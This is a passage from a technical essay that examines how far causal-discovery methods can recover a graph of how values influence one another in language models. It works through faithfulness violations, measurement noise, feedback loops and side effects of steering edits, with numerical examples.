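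Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, consider FCI's output too general and object that it gives no information about how hidden variables affect one another. The second objection matters here because the sceptic argued that any causal arrows must connect internal states, which the scores measure only indirectly.

### Recovering hidden variables from the questions

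Another group of methods starts from the answers to individual questions and tries to recover both the hidden variables behind them and the arrows between those variables. Four questions are enough to show why this can work. Suppose that one hidden variable affects the answers with strengths a, b, c and d, and that every variable has a standard deviation of 1. The answers to questions 1 and 2 then correlate at ab, those to questions 3 and 4 at cd, and so on, so

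r₁₂ · r₃₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ = r₁₄ · r₂₃ = abcd.

If the answers instead formed a causal chain, with effects p, q and s between neighbours, the first product would be ps and the other two would be pq²s. The correlations can therefore reveal an unmeasured cause.

These methods need strong assumptions about the questions to recover a whole graph. In the simpler of the two cases that Ng and colleagues study, each question depends on exactly one hidden variable, each hidden variable has at least three questions, and questions cannot affect one another. All effects are linear, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the correlations satisfy a broader version of faithfulness.

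In *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) allow some questions to depend on several hidden variables, but still require each hidden variable to have at least two questions that depend only on it. If several hidden variables always share the same causes and effects, the method treats them as a group, and the group needs twice as many such questions as it has members. The algorithm starts with every hidden variable connected to every question and to every other hidden variable, then deletes connections as long as the graph can still reproduce the correlations.

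Both methods identify the arrows between hidden variables only up to an equivalence class, so they still could not distinguish the chain from the fork.

Dong and colleagues tested their algorithm on 19,719 people's answers to 25 questions from a Big Five personality questionnaire. The algorithm connected every question to the trait it was meant to measure, although it had no information about which trait that was. It also connected some questions to additional traits. For example, "I feel comfortable around people" depended on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The graph fitted the data better than the standard five-trait model, with a comparative fit index of 0.874 against 0.767, where 1 is perfect. Both are below 0.90, the minimum under a common rule of thumb.

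In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) discuss an analysis of all 50 questions from the same questionnaire, with close to 20,000 respondents. The analysis used methods that also allow questions to affect one another, and its graph includes arrows between individual questions about openness. Dong and colleagues' algorithm could not have drawn those arrows, because its assumptions exclude them. Zheng and colleagues warn that a hidden variable in such a graph may be a known trait, a mixture of several groups of questions, a response style or a product of the method's assumptions.

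They also worry about AI agents that help with the analysis. An agent might add a plausible-looking arrow, or loosen a threshold until a hidden variable appears, and nobody could then tell whether the result came from the data or from the agent's training text. They argue that agents may explain methods and results but should not supply edges or directions. By that standard, the graph GPT-4o drew for Kang and colleagues can serve as a comparison but not as evidence about how values affect one another.

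The assumption that answers do not affect one another holds better for language models than for people if each question is asked in a separate run. Other assumptions are more doubtful, because answers to paraphrased questions share an additional cause, and a tendency to say yes would affect every answer, so no answer would depend on achievement alone.

Kang and colleagues' existing data would also be a hard test. Their training set has at least 250 questions, ten times as many as Dong and colleagues used for the Big Five. Each row includes a random 40% of the questions, so any two appear together in about 400 of the 2,525 rows. Dong and colleagues tested their method in simulations with about 15 observed variables and 5 hidden ones. On a measure that penalizes both missed and false connections, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 with 1,000 rows and 0.60 with 100.

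## Can statistical independence be trusted to show missing arrows?

Even if the table of scores included every common cause, the PC algorithm would still have to infer missing arrows from missing correlations. That inference requires faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel. A cancellation can make the algorithm delete one real arrow and reverse another.

### How cancelling effects reverse an arrow

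Take the earlier example in which achievement raises understanding by 0.6, each unit of understanding raises empathy by 0.5, and achievement also lowers empathy directly by 0.3. If all three scores have a standard deviation of 1, their correlations are

achievement and understanding: 0.6,

understanding and empathy: 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = 0.32,

achievement and empathy: −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

The algorithm finds that achievement and empathy are independent, so it deletes the line between them. It then treats understanding as a collider, because both values are still connected to understanding and the algorithm did not hold understanding constant when it deleted the line. It therefore points both arrows into understanding, which reverses the true arrow from understanding to empathy. An engineer who trusted this graph would expect raising understanding to have no effect on empathy, but each one-unit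 increase in understanding raises empathy by 0.5. More data would not help, because a true collider with effects of 0.6 and 0.32 would produce the same correlations.

Approximate cancellation can also hide a direct effect. With 2,525 independent rows, the test tends to miss correlations weaker than about 0.04, so the algorithm would usually delete the line for any direct effect between −0.34 and −0.26. With 101 rows, the range is −0.50 to −0.10.

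### How often do effects cancel?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. If effect sizes come from any smooth distribution, the probability that the direct effect is exactly −0.3 is zero.

*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* replies that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people often encounter them because nobody picks numbers at random. Some systems survive because their effects balance. For example, sea slugs in estuaries have several mechanisms that keep the salinity of their cells steady as the salinity of the water changes. Internal and external salinity then look independent, even though the water affects the cells. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, also expects faithfulness violations to be widespread in self-regulating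 systems, but denies that this is a problem for causal inference in general.

Safety training might balance a language model's values in a similar way. If a more helpful role makes the model more willing to share dangerous details, and trainers penalise any increase in harmful answers, training would favour models in which extra caution offsets that willingness. Helpfulness would then look unrelated to harm. This is a conjecture. It matters less for Kang and colleagues' graphs, because their 17 values include neither helpfulness nor harmlessness.

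A more ordinary risk is that two opposed values look unrelated. Opposition alone produces a negative correlation, which the algorithm can detect, but a shared cause may cancel it. Suppose a readiness to say yes raises both achievement and benevolence by 0.5 per unit, which adds 0.25 to their correlation. If achievement also lowers benevolence by 0.25 per unit, the correlation is zero. The algorithm would then remove the line between them even if the readiness to say yes had its own column in the data, because it tests each pair before it holds anything constant.

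Effects can also cancel across contexts. *When Dependence Disappears* describes an ecosystem where predators' effect on prey growth changes sign between phases, so the two look almost independent in the pooled data. Ambition might likewise make a sales director less empathetic but a hospice nurse more empathetic, since a nurse succeeds by comforting patients. If roles were split evenly between these two kinds and the effects were equally strong, the correlation across all roles would be zero.

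Kang and colleagues found that one SAE feature could raise a value in some roles and lower it in others. Their noise ratio is low when a feature moves a value mostly in one direction. For the ten values in their main results, the average ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 in Gemma and from 0.04 to 0.19 in Llama. Reversals were therefore uncommon, but these figures describe the effects of features on values, not the effects of values on one another.

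The most general reply to the measure-zero defence is that samples are finite, so near-cancellation causes the same errors as exact cancellation. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-cancellation is. They generated random acyclic graphs with effects spread evenly between −1 and 1, and looked for correlations that were close to zero even though the graph implied a dependence. Among graphs with 10 variables, each connected to two others on average, nearly all had at least one such correlation below 0.1, about 90% had one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001.

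They also proved lower bounds for simple graphs. For a tree of p variables, the share with at least one correlation below λ among those the PC algorithm relies on is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

With 17 values and λ = 0.04, roughly the weakest correlation that Kang and colleagues' test would detect in independent rows, this gives 48%. A tree has only one route between any two variables, so effects along different routes can't cancel, and all of these failures come from weak arrows. If the 17 values instead form a ring whose arrows don't all point the same way around, the corresponding bound is 86%.

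These percentages overstate how much of a typical graph the algorithm gets wrong, because a single small correlation counts as a failure even if the algorithm gets everything else right. They also depend on the even spread of effect sizes. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects, failures became much rarer in trees but hardly any rarer in densely connected graphs, where effects along many routes can cancel each other.

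### Why a large sample is no guarantee

Suppose the direct effect of achievement on empathy is almost cancelled out. To detect the remaining correlation four times out of five, the test needs about 800 independent rows if that correlation is 0.1, about 80,000 if it is 0.01, and about 8 million if it is 0.001. Given enough rows, the algorithm will get the right answer for any one faithful model. But no single sample size is large enough for every faithful model, and nobody knows beforehand how close the true effects come to cancelling.

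Statisticians call the first property pointwise consistency. The stronger property, uniform consistency, limits the worst error rate at a given sample size. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) cites a proof by Robins and colleagues that if we assume only the Markov condition and faithfulness, no informative method is uniformly consistent unless the order of the variables is known.

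Zhang and Spirtes show that strong faithfulness restores uniform consistency. This assumption requires every connection to produce a correlation above some fixed number λ. Any positive λ is enough, but simulations by Uhler and colleagues suggest the assumption often fails when λ is large enough to be useful. A milder assumption requires only that a small correlation indicate a small direct effect. It allows weak arrows, but the algorithm then sometimes returns "no conclusion". The example of achievement and empathy violates this assumption too, because the correlation is zero and the direct effect is −0.3.

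Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, offer a guarantee under a much weaker form of faithfulness. Their version of the PC algorithm runs more tests and marks directions as ambiguous when the results conflict. On average, the share of false claims in its output is at most

(Δ + 1) · α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level, and p is the chance that a preliminary step misses a connection it needs. With at most four neighbours per value and α = 0.05, the limit is 25% plus p.

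This guarantee would not protect the engineer from the reversed arrow, because it counts a claim as false only if the claim contradicts an independence that the true graph implies. In the example, all three values are directly connected, so the true graph implies no independences and the reversed arrow does not count as an error. The method also assumes causal sufficiency and linear effects with normally distributed noise.

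### Scores that arithmetic ties together

Some scoring methods create or hide correlations in the data before any algorithm runs. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires often subtract each respondent's average rating from that respondent's scores, because some people give high ratings to everything. Each respondent's ten centred scores then add up to zero. If the original scores were unrelated and equally variable, every pair of centred scores would correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. With the other eight held constant, any two would correlate at exactly −1, because one can rise only if the other falls.

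Centring can also hide a real connection. If just two of the ten original scores were related, with a correlation of 0.12, centring would reduce that correlation to about zero.

Forced choices have similar effects, since a model that ranks ten values cannot move one up without moving another down. Kang and colleagues' scores avoid this problem because the model answers each question separately and the score is a plain average. A value graph built from rankings or centred scores would need a method that accounts for the fixed total.

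### Noisy scores and false lines

Noise can make the algorithm keep a line that it should delete. Suppose tradition affects security only through conformity, with a correlation of 0.7 at each step. Tradition and security then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and holding conformity constant would reduce this to zero. But the algorithm can hold only the conformity score constant. Suppose that this score has a reliability of 0.6, which means that 60% of its variance reflects conformity and the rest is noise. If the other two scores contain no noise, the conformity score correlates with each of them at 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54. Holding it constant leaves a correlation of

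(0.49 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²) = 0.28

between tradition and security, and the algorithm keeps a false line between them. A correlation of 0.28 typically passes the test even with 101 rows. If all three scores had a reliability of 0.6, the remaining correlation would be 0.14, still well above the 0.04 that 2,525 independent rows can detect. With that many rows and noise only in the conformity score, the score would need a reliability of about 0.96 before the algorithm usually deleted the line.

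Measurement noise can also reverse arrows. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain in which exercise burns calories and burning calories causes weight loss. A researcher who measures the calories badly may find that exercise and measured calories are independent once weight loss is held constant, and conclude that losing weight burns calories. In a numerical version of the chain with 100 samples, this mistake occurred once noise made up more than about 30% of the variance in the measurement of the middle variable. The errors also change with the sample size, so a second study of the same system may produce a different graph.

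Kang and colleagues do not report the reliability of their scores, but the shortest scales, with only about six questions per score, are probably quite noisy. If answers to different questions about a value correlate at 0.2 on average, a score based on six questions has a reliability of

(6 × 0.2) / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6.

The random choice of questions adds further noise. Each row draws a different six of a short scale's 15 training questions. If a model gave the same answers in every role, with 10 of the 15 favouring achievement and 5 going against it, its score would still vary from row to row with a standard deviation of about 0.31, where scores range from −1 to 1.

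### 136 pairs and 2,525 related rows

Because the 2,525 rows share roles and features, Fisher's Z test would reject independence too often even if no role or feature tended to move any two values together. Suppose roles account for 40% of the variance in each score, features account for 10%, and their effects on different values are independent. Some pairs of values will still rise and fall together across the 101 roles by chance, and repeating each role 25 times makes these chance correlations look like strong evidence of dependence. The table then provides about as much information about a correlation as 440 independent rows. A test at the 0.05 level would wrongly reject independence about 40% of the time, so the first round of tests would leave lines between more than 50 of the 136 pairs.

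With truly independent rows, the first round would leave about seven such lines. Later rounds would remove some of them, because a line survives only if every test on it rejects independence. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) uses this rule to give each line a p-value, the largest from its tests. If two tests give 0.03 and 0.04, the line gets 0.04. Researchers can then limit the expected share of false lines in the whole graph. The calculation assumes that no test misses a real dependence. That is optimistic, because a single miss deletes a real line and 17 values allow 16,456 possible tests with up to two others held constant.

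The graphs' success with new roles suggests that some of their lines are real, but an engineer who wants to steer achievement needs to know which ones.

### Checks on the graph

Kang and colleagues present one graph per model, from one algorithm at one threshold. They could measure its stability by repeatedly drawing half of the 101 roles, keeping all 25 rows for each, and rerunning the algorithm. The share of runs in which an arrow appears would show how much it depends on particular roles. They should draw whole roles because a random half of the rows would include nearly every role and make the graph look more stable than it is. They should test the features in the same way.

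Running the algorithm at stricter thresholds, such as 0.01 and 0.001, would show which lines barely passed. Running other algorithms would show which arrows depend on the PC algorithm stopping at the first independence it finds. The conservative PC algorithm, for example, looks for other sets of variables that make a pair independent, and marks a direction as ambiguous if those sets give conflicting results. In a four-variable example from Jahn and colleagues, cancelling routes lead the ordinary algorithm to draw two false colliders, which the conservative version marks as ambiguous.

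Noise is easier to reduce in a language model than in people, who get tired of answering questions. Asking all 15 training questions in every row would remove the noise from random selection and, in the example above, raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.79. But reaching 0.96 would take nearly 100 questions per value. Researchers would therefore also need to estimate the noise, for instance from how well two halves of each scale agree, and subtract it from the variances before running the tests.

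Blom and colleagues propose a correction for noise that has not been measured directly. Their method uses the correlations among four variables to find an upper limit on the noise, and returns "unknown" when noise within that limit could change a test's result. The correction made causal conclusions more accurate in simulations, but on real protein data it was not significantly better than the ordinary test.

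None of these checks would catch the cancellation between achievement and empathy. The false collider would appear in nearly every resample and at every reasonable threshold, and less noise would make it clearer. The conservative algorithm would draw it too, because no second set of variables makes achievement and empathy independent. To find the mistake, someone would have to raise understanding without directly changing empathy and see whether empathy rises.

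## Do values influence one another in both directions?

Kang and colleagues' graphs contain no loops because the PC algorithm assumes acyclicity. If achievement lowers empathy and empathy also lowers achievement, the algorithm's output cannot include both arrows.

### Layers and value scores

The best argument for acyclicity comes from how a language model computes. The model produces each token (a word or part of a word) with a forward pass, in which the activations at each layer depend only on earlier layers, at the same token and the tokens before it. An activation at layer 12 can affect layer 13 but not layer 11. If every node in the graph were the activations at one layer and one token, the graph could not contain a loop.

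A value score covers many layers, tokens and questions. Suppose a leaning towards achievement at layer 10 weakens a leaning towards empathy at layer 11, which then affects the leaning towards achievement at layer 12. Both effects run forward through the layers, but a graph with one node per value needs an arrow in each direction. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, describe the same problem in economics. Demand affects later supply and supply affects later demand, so there is no loop when each is tracked over time. But these effects take days or weeks, and the usual statistics average over much longer periods, so supply and demand appear to affect each other at the same time.

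A model's late layers can influence its early ones through the text it generates, because every layer processes each new token on the next pass. Kang and colleagues' models write a short thought before they answer yes or no, so a remark about perfectionism could change how much weight a model gives to other people's feelings a few words later, or the reverse.

When results are averaged over questions, a value graph can need arrows in both directions between two values even if no single run contains a feedback loop. Achievement might affect the model's answers about empathy in some runs, while empathy affects its answers about achievement in others. Steering either value would then change the other's score, so the graph would need both arrows.

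### One correlation, many explanations

Conflict between two values is a reason to expect each to influence the other. If pursuing success leaves less room for helping others, the reverse is also true. Schwartz's circle doesn't give this conflict a direction, so anyone who represents it in an acyclic graph has to choose one. However, conflict doesn't prove mutual influence, because two values may compete for priority without influencing each other.

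Correlations cannot settle the matter. Let a be the effect of one unit of achievement on empathy, and b the effect of one unit of empathy on achievement. In a linear model,

achievement = b · empathy + u,

empathy = a · achievement + w,

where u and w stand for everything else that affects each score. Suppose that u and w are independent and that both scores have a standard deviation of 1. If r is the correlation between the scores, the covariance of u and w is r − a − b + abr. Setting this to zero gives

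r = (a + b) / (1 + ab).

This is one equation with two unknowns. For a correlation of −0.30, every a between −1 and 1 has a matching b. The table gives four solutions, rounded to two decimals.

| Structure | Effect of achievement on empathy (a) | Effect of empathy on achievement (b) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement → empathy | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Empathy → achievement | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
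| Each lowers the other | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Achievement lowers empathy, empathy raises achievement | −0.50 | 0.24 | −0.30 |

The whole covariance matrix is the same in every row, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, no amount of data can distinguish the four structures. In the last row, empathy raises achievement even though the two are negatively correlated.

### Steering each value in turn

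Steering experiments can show whether two values influence each other. If achievement affects empathy, directly or through other values, the causal graph has a path of arrows from achievement to empathy. If empathy also affects achievement, a second path leads back, and the two paths form a loop. An acyclic graph has no loops, so at most one of any two values in it can affect the other. The value graph therefore contains a loop if steering achievement changes empathy, steering empathy changes achievement, and each edit directly changes only its own value.

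Shifting the values is enough for this test. Suppose the last row of the table is true and an edit pushes achievement up by 1. Empathy falls, which pulls achievement partway back down, so achievement ends up 0.89 higher and empathy 0.45 lower. Dividing the change in empathy by the change in achievement gives a = −0.50. Steering empathy gives b in the same way.

Loops can be harder to detect than single arrows because each of the two effects may be weaker. To detect a fall of 0.30 four times out of five, a researcher needs about 175 steered runs and 175 unsteered ones in different roles. A fall of 0.15 requires about 700 of each, although comparing the same role with and without steering would reduce these numbers. If a study doesn't find effects in both directions, there could still be a loop, since one effect might be too weak to detect or might act along routes that cancel each other out.

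If an edit directly changes both values, the results can look like a loop. Suppose empathy and achievement don't affect each other, but their steering vectors, each of length 1, have a dot product of −0.2. Adding either vector then moves the activations by −0.2 along the other. Because this shift is the same in both directions, overlapping vectors will make an influence look mutual. The effects that Abootorabi and colleagues measured in both directions therefore aren't enough to establish a loop.

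### Prompts that target opposed values

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards several values at once. The study covers ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3. Each prompt describes a person who values or rejects certain things, either strongly or slightly, and the model answers as that person. A judge model then ranks the answer against reference texts to give a score from −10 to 10 for each value.

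When a prompt set targets for two similar values, their effects roughly added up, as expected. Opposed values traded off. When a prompt told the model to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, Kim and colleagues expected both scores to fall. But for opposed pairs, one score often fell markedly while the other fell less or rose slightly. They describe conformity as dominating hedonism. In prompts with five values, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the outcome. For example, the conformity score could fall even when the prompt told the model to value conformity slightly, if it also told the model to value universalism strongly.

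These results suggest that the values interact, but a loop is only one possible explanation. If each one-unit rise in conformity lowers hedonism by 0.8 and hedonism has no effect on conformity, a prompt that directly pushes both down by 1 lowers conformity by 1 and hedonism by only 0.2. If each one-unit rise in hedonism also lowers conformity by 0.2, the same prompt lowers conformity by 0.95 and hedonism by 0.24. These two outcomes would be hard to tell apart.

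The imbalance could also arise without any influence between the two values. When Kim and colleagues steered values one at a time, conformity hardly moved in either direction and hedonism was hard to steer toward negative targets, so a small fall in either can be explained without influence from the other. They also calibrated each value's scale separately, which makes it difficult to compare the sizes of the falls in conformity and hedonism.

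The main obstacle is that these prompts always target both values, so the results do not show how hedonism changes when a prompt targets only conformity. The single-value prompts could show this, but Kim and colleagues report only the target value's score for them. They could also score those answers on the other values, because their method works for any value with reference texts. Even then, a two-way effect might only reflect what the model has learned about people who reject conformity or hedonism.

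### A method that rules out loops in advance

Some researchers have applied causal discovery to a model's activations, but this does not necessarily test acyclicity. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) looked for causal structure among SAE features in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The features came from reasoning problems and do not represent values. For each problem, they averaged the layer 12 activations over all tokens, and they built a graph from the 64 most often active features.

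Their method searches for arrow strengths that predict each feature from the others, and penalises loops. If W is the table of arrow strengths and W∘W is the same table with each entry squared, the penalty is

tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64.

The exponential adds up routes of every length through the graph, and the trace (tr) keeps only those that return to their starting point. Subtracting 64 removes the routes of length zero, one for each feature, so the penalty is zero only if the graph has no loops. The three graphs that Meherab and colleagues learned have between 226 and 260 arrows and a penalty close to zero. Because the method penalizes loops, their absence is not evidence about GPT-2.

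Without the penalty, the graphs' average score on a measure of causal influence fell from about 5.7 to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But they computed the score from the graph itself. They set a feature to zero, used the learned arrow strengths to calculate the effect on other features, and compared features with many outgoing arrows to randomly chosen ones. They did not edit GPT-2's activations, so the score cannot show whether influence in the model runs in only one direction.

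Two activations at layer 12 also cannot affect each other in the same forward pass, because both depend only on earlier layers. The correct causal graph of these 64 features therefore has no arrows, and their correlations must come from the prompt and the earlier layers. The same would be true of a value graph built from activations at one layer.

### What theory offers for graphs with loops

Researchers can drop the assumption of acyclicity, but the mathematics gets harder. The equations of an acyclic model always have exactly one solution. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) explains that a model with loops may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with one solution into one with none.

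Suppose achievement and power each raise the other by 1 per unit. Achievement also raises empathy by 0.5 per unit, and empathy lowers power by 1 per unit. Empathy therefore limits how far achievement and power raise each other, and the equations have a single solution. If an experimenter fixes empathy, it no longer responds to achievement, so achievement and power push each other up or down without limit, except in the rare case where the other influences balance exactly. A real language model would still answer, and its value scores would stay between −1 and 1, so the linear equations would have to fail somewhere.

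*Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) proves that the PC algorithm's output remains correct for many systems with loops, provided we read the plain lines differently. Values in the same loop are all joined by plain lines, so an arrow between two values rules out any loop that contains both. A plain line only shows that a loop is possible. If the output is achievement – power – empathy, achievement and power might affect each other, or only one might affect the other.

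The proof still assumes causal sufficiency and requires σ-faithfulness, a version of faithfulness adapted to loops. Under σ-faithfulness, holding a value constant blocks an influence only where the influence leaves that value's loop. Mooij and Claassen note that this assumption excludes linear systems, so the proof does not apply to Kang and colleagues' graphs if the effects among values are linear. If the effects are nonlinear, the Fisher's Z test used for those graphs may miss real dependences because it measures linear correlation.

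Experiments can identify a graph with loops more fully than observational data can. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that a linear model's arrows and their strengths are identifiable if, for every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes the first and does not intervene on the second. The result does not assume faithfulness or causal sufficiency.

For 17 values, setting one value per experiment would take 17 experiments. If each experiment can set several values independently, six are enough. There are 20 ways to choose three experiments out of six, so each value can have its own combination of three in which the researcher sets it. No combination contains another, so for any two values, such as achievement and empathy, one experiment sets the first but not the second, and another sets the second but not the first. Each experiment would set eight or nine values at once.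 An acyclic graph without hidden causes would need five experiments, so allowing for loops and hidden causes adds only one. Having to assume that all effects are linear is a bigger drawback than the extra experiment.

The method also separates direct from indirect effects when values reinforce each other. Suppose setting achievement 1 higher raises power by 0.5 and lowers empathy by 0.25, while setting power 1 higher raises achievement by 0.4 and lowers empathy by 0.5. Let x be the direct effect of achievement on empathy, and y the direct effect of power on empathy. Then

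x + 0.5y = −0.25,

0.4x + y = −0.5.

The solution is x = 0 and y = −0.5, so achievement lowers empathy only through power, even though achievement and power form a loop.

Hyttinen and colleagues assume that the experimenter sets values outright. The algorithm in *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines, 2010) also accepts soft interventions, so steering that only shifts values could be enough.

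Hyttinen and colleagues also assume that the system settles into an equilibrium while the intervention stays in place. In the loop where each value lowers the other by 0.15, each trip around the loop multiplies a change by 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02, so a few layers might be enough for the values to settle. The assumption is harder to meet in a conversation. When Kim and colleagues told two models to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, but only in the first of 100 turns, the effect gradually faded. A researcher studying feedback between values through the conversation's text would have to keep steering throughout.

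Doing this for 17 values would require an edit for each value that measurably changes that value without directly changing the others. Kim and colleagues tried steering vectors for Schwartz's values on Qwen3-32B, a larger model than Gemma-2B or Llama3-8B. The vectors shifted some values, but even the largest shifts gave only limited control.

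## Does a steering edit change one value at a time?

Most theorems about experiments on causal graphs need interventions that directly change only the variables they target, and real steering edits may not meet that condition.

### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose a researcher has one edit for understanding and one for empathy, and measures how each edit changes both scores. The numbers are invented.

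| | Edit for understanding | Edit for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in understanding | 1 | 0 |
| Change in empathy | 0.5 | 1 |

Call this table R, for responses. If all effects are linear, R is the product of two other tables. The first, T, records how the values affect one another: each entry is the total change in one value when something pushes another up by 1. The second, D, records how much each edit writes directly into each value. To find an edit's effect on empathy, we multiply what it writes into each value by that value's effect on empathy, and add up the results. In matrix notation,

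R = T · D.

The researcher observes only R. If both edits are clean, meaning that each directly changes only its own value, D has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D then changes nothing, so T equals R, and understanding raises empathy by 0.5. But R would be the same if D equaled R and T had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In that case neither value affects the other, and the edit for understanding directly raises empathy by 0.5. Many other combinations of T and D fit R equally well.

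| Effect of understanding on empathy | Amount the understanding edit writes directly into empathy | Observed change in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the last row, understanding lowers empathy even though the edit for understanding raises empathy. Randomising the edits or adding more roles would make the estimate of R more precise but would not show which row is true.

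Adding more edits doesn't help by itself if the edits aren't clean. With 17 values, 17 edits give 17 × 17 = 289 responses, and there are 17 × 16 = 272 possible direct effects among the values. If every edit is clean, D adds only 17 unknown strengths, so the number of unknowns matches the number of responses. If any edit might write into any value, D adds 289 unknowns instead. Each further edit then adds 17 responses but also 17 unknowns, so there are always 272 more unknowns than responses.

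Knowing that some entries in D are zero helps. To work out how the other 16 values affect empathy, a researcher needs at least 16 edits that do not directly change empathy and that move the other values in sufficiently different ways. Each edit may change several of the other values, so these edits are easier to find than edits that change only one value. But the researcher still needs a reason to believe that they do not change empathy directly.

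### Side effects of real edits

Some published side effects are too large to explain easily by one trait acting on another. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a table like R for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference, with effects measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). The vectors for persistence and risk calibration shifted their own traits by 0.52 and 0.40, but shifted autonomy most, with a d of 1.29. If persistence alone caused the change in autonomy, raising persistence by one standard deviation would have to raise autonomy by about 2.5 standard deviations. The vector more plausibly acts on autonomy directly. The paper concludes that all five vectors act on a shared disposition towards agency.

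Other side effects are milder. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also made a model more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% of the increase in nervousness. The vectors for the two traits correlated at 0.60, so in this case their overlap was a poor guide to the size of the side effect.

Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison of steering methods gives stronger evidence that edits directly affect values other than the target. Some methods changed related values roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts. Others steered the target about as accurately but changed related values unpredictably. T describes the model, so it shouldn't depend on the steering method, and two clean edits that raise the target equally should have the same side effects. Since the side effects differed, at least some of the edits probably changed other values directly.

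One remedy is to make the steering vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried this for five personality traits. Doing so reduced the overlap but made steering much less effective, so the final method separates only the pairs that overlap most.

Even if two steering vectors are orthogonal, adding one can change both values. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, x and y, and the vectors for understanding and empathy are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If later layers compute empathy as 0.5x + y, adding the understanding vector also raises empathy by 0.5. A steering vector's effect depends on how later layers use the activations, which the angle between two vectors doesn't show.

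A steering vector is usually made by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from the average on another. The result is also likely to mix concepts, because it includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues split such vectors into parts by training a small sparse autoencoder on differences between activations. A vector for medical text separated into parts for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and references to research. Most parts had more consistent effects across prompts than the original vector, although some of the improvement came from discarding parts that were hard to interpret. The method does not guarantee that each part corresponds to one concept.

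### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, so we cannot tell from a model's behaviour which one represents a trait.

Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations at one layer into a change in the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. The null space of J contains the directions that have no effect on the logits. If v₀ is in the null space, then J · v₀ = 0 and

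J · (v + v₀) = J · v.

For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three activations, a steering vector can contain any number in the third position without changing its effect on the output.

The algebra is correct, but the size of the null space in a real model is less clear. A model has more logits than activations at any one layer, so every direction may have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But a direction in which the activations rarely vary could still affect later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check this. If each prompt supplied one set of activations, 200 prompts could have shown variation in at most 199 directions.

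They also tested the idea on behaviour. For five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, they made steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then added random vectors orthogonal to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the outputs. The scores with and without the random vectors differed by an average effect size (d) of 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

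These numbers mean little unless the original vectors had a clear effect, because two vectors that do nothing would also give similar scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that the vectors reliably changed behaviour and plot the scores at different steering strengths, but do not report effect sizes relative to no steering. One result suggests that some effects were weak. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) produced outputs that differed by a d of only 0.19. If the first vector strongly raised sentiment, we would expect the second to lower it.

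The added vectors may also have been too small to matter. Each had a length of 1, but the steering vectors were not scaled to that length. If a steering vector had a length of 10, adding one of these vectors would change its direction by less than 6 degrees.

A further test added orthogonal vectors of the same length as the steering vectors. In Qwen, steering moved the logits by 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and the orthogonal addition moved them by another 41 to 118. The additions were therefore far from the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were only about 0.7 times as large as the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. But replacing one vector with another of the same length changes the activations by about √2 times as much as adding one, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model had no null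 space.

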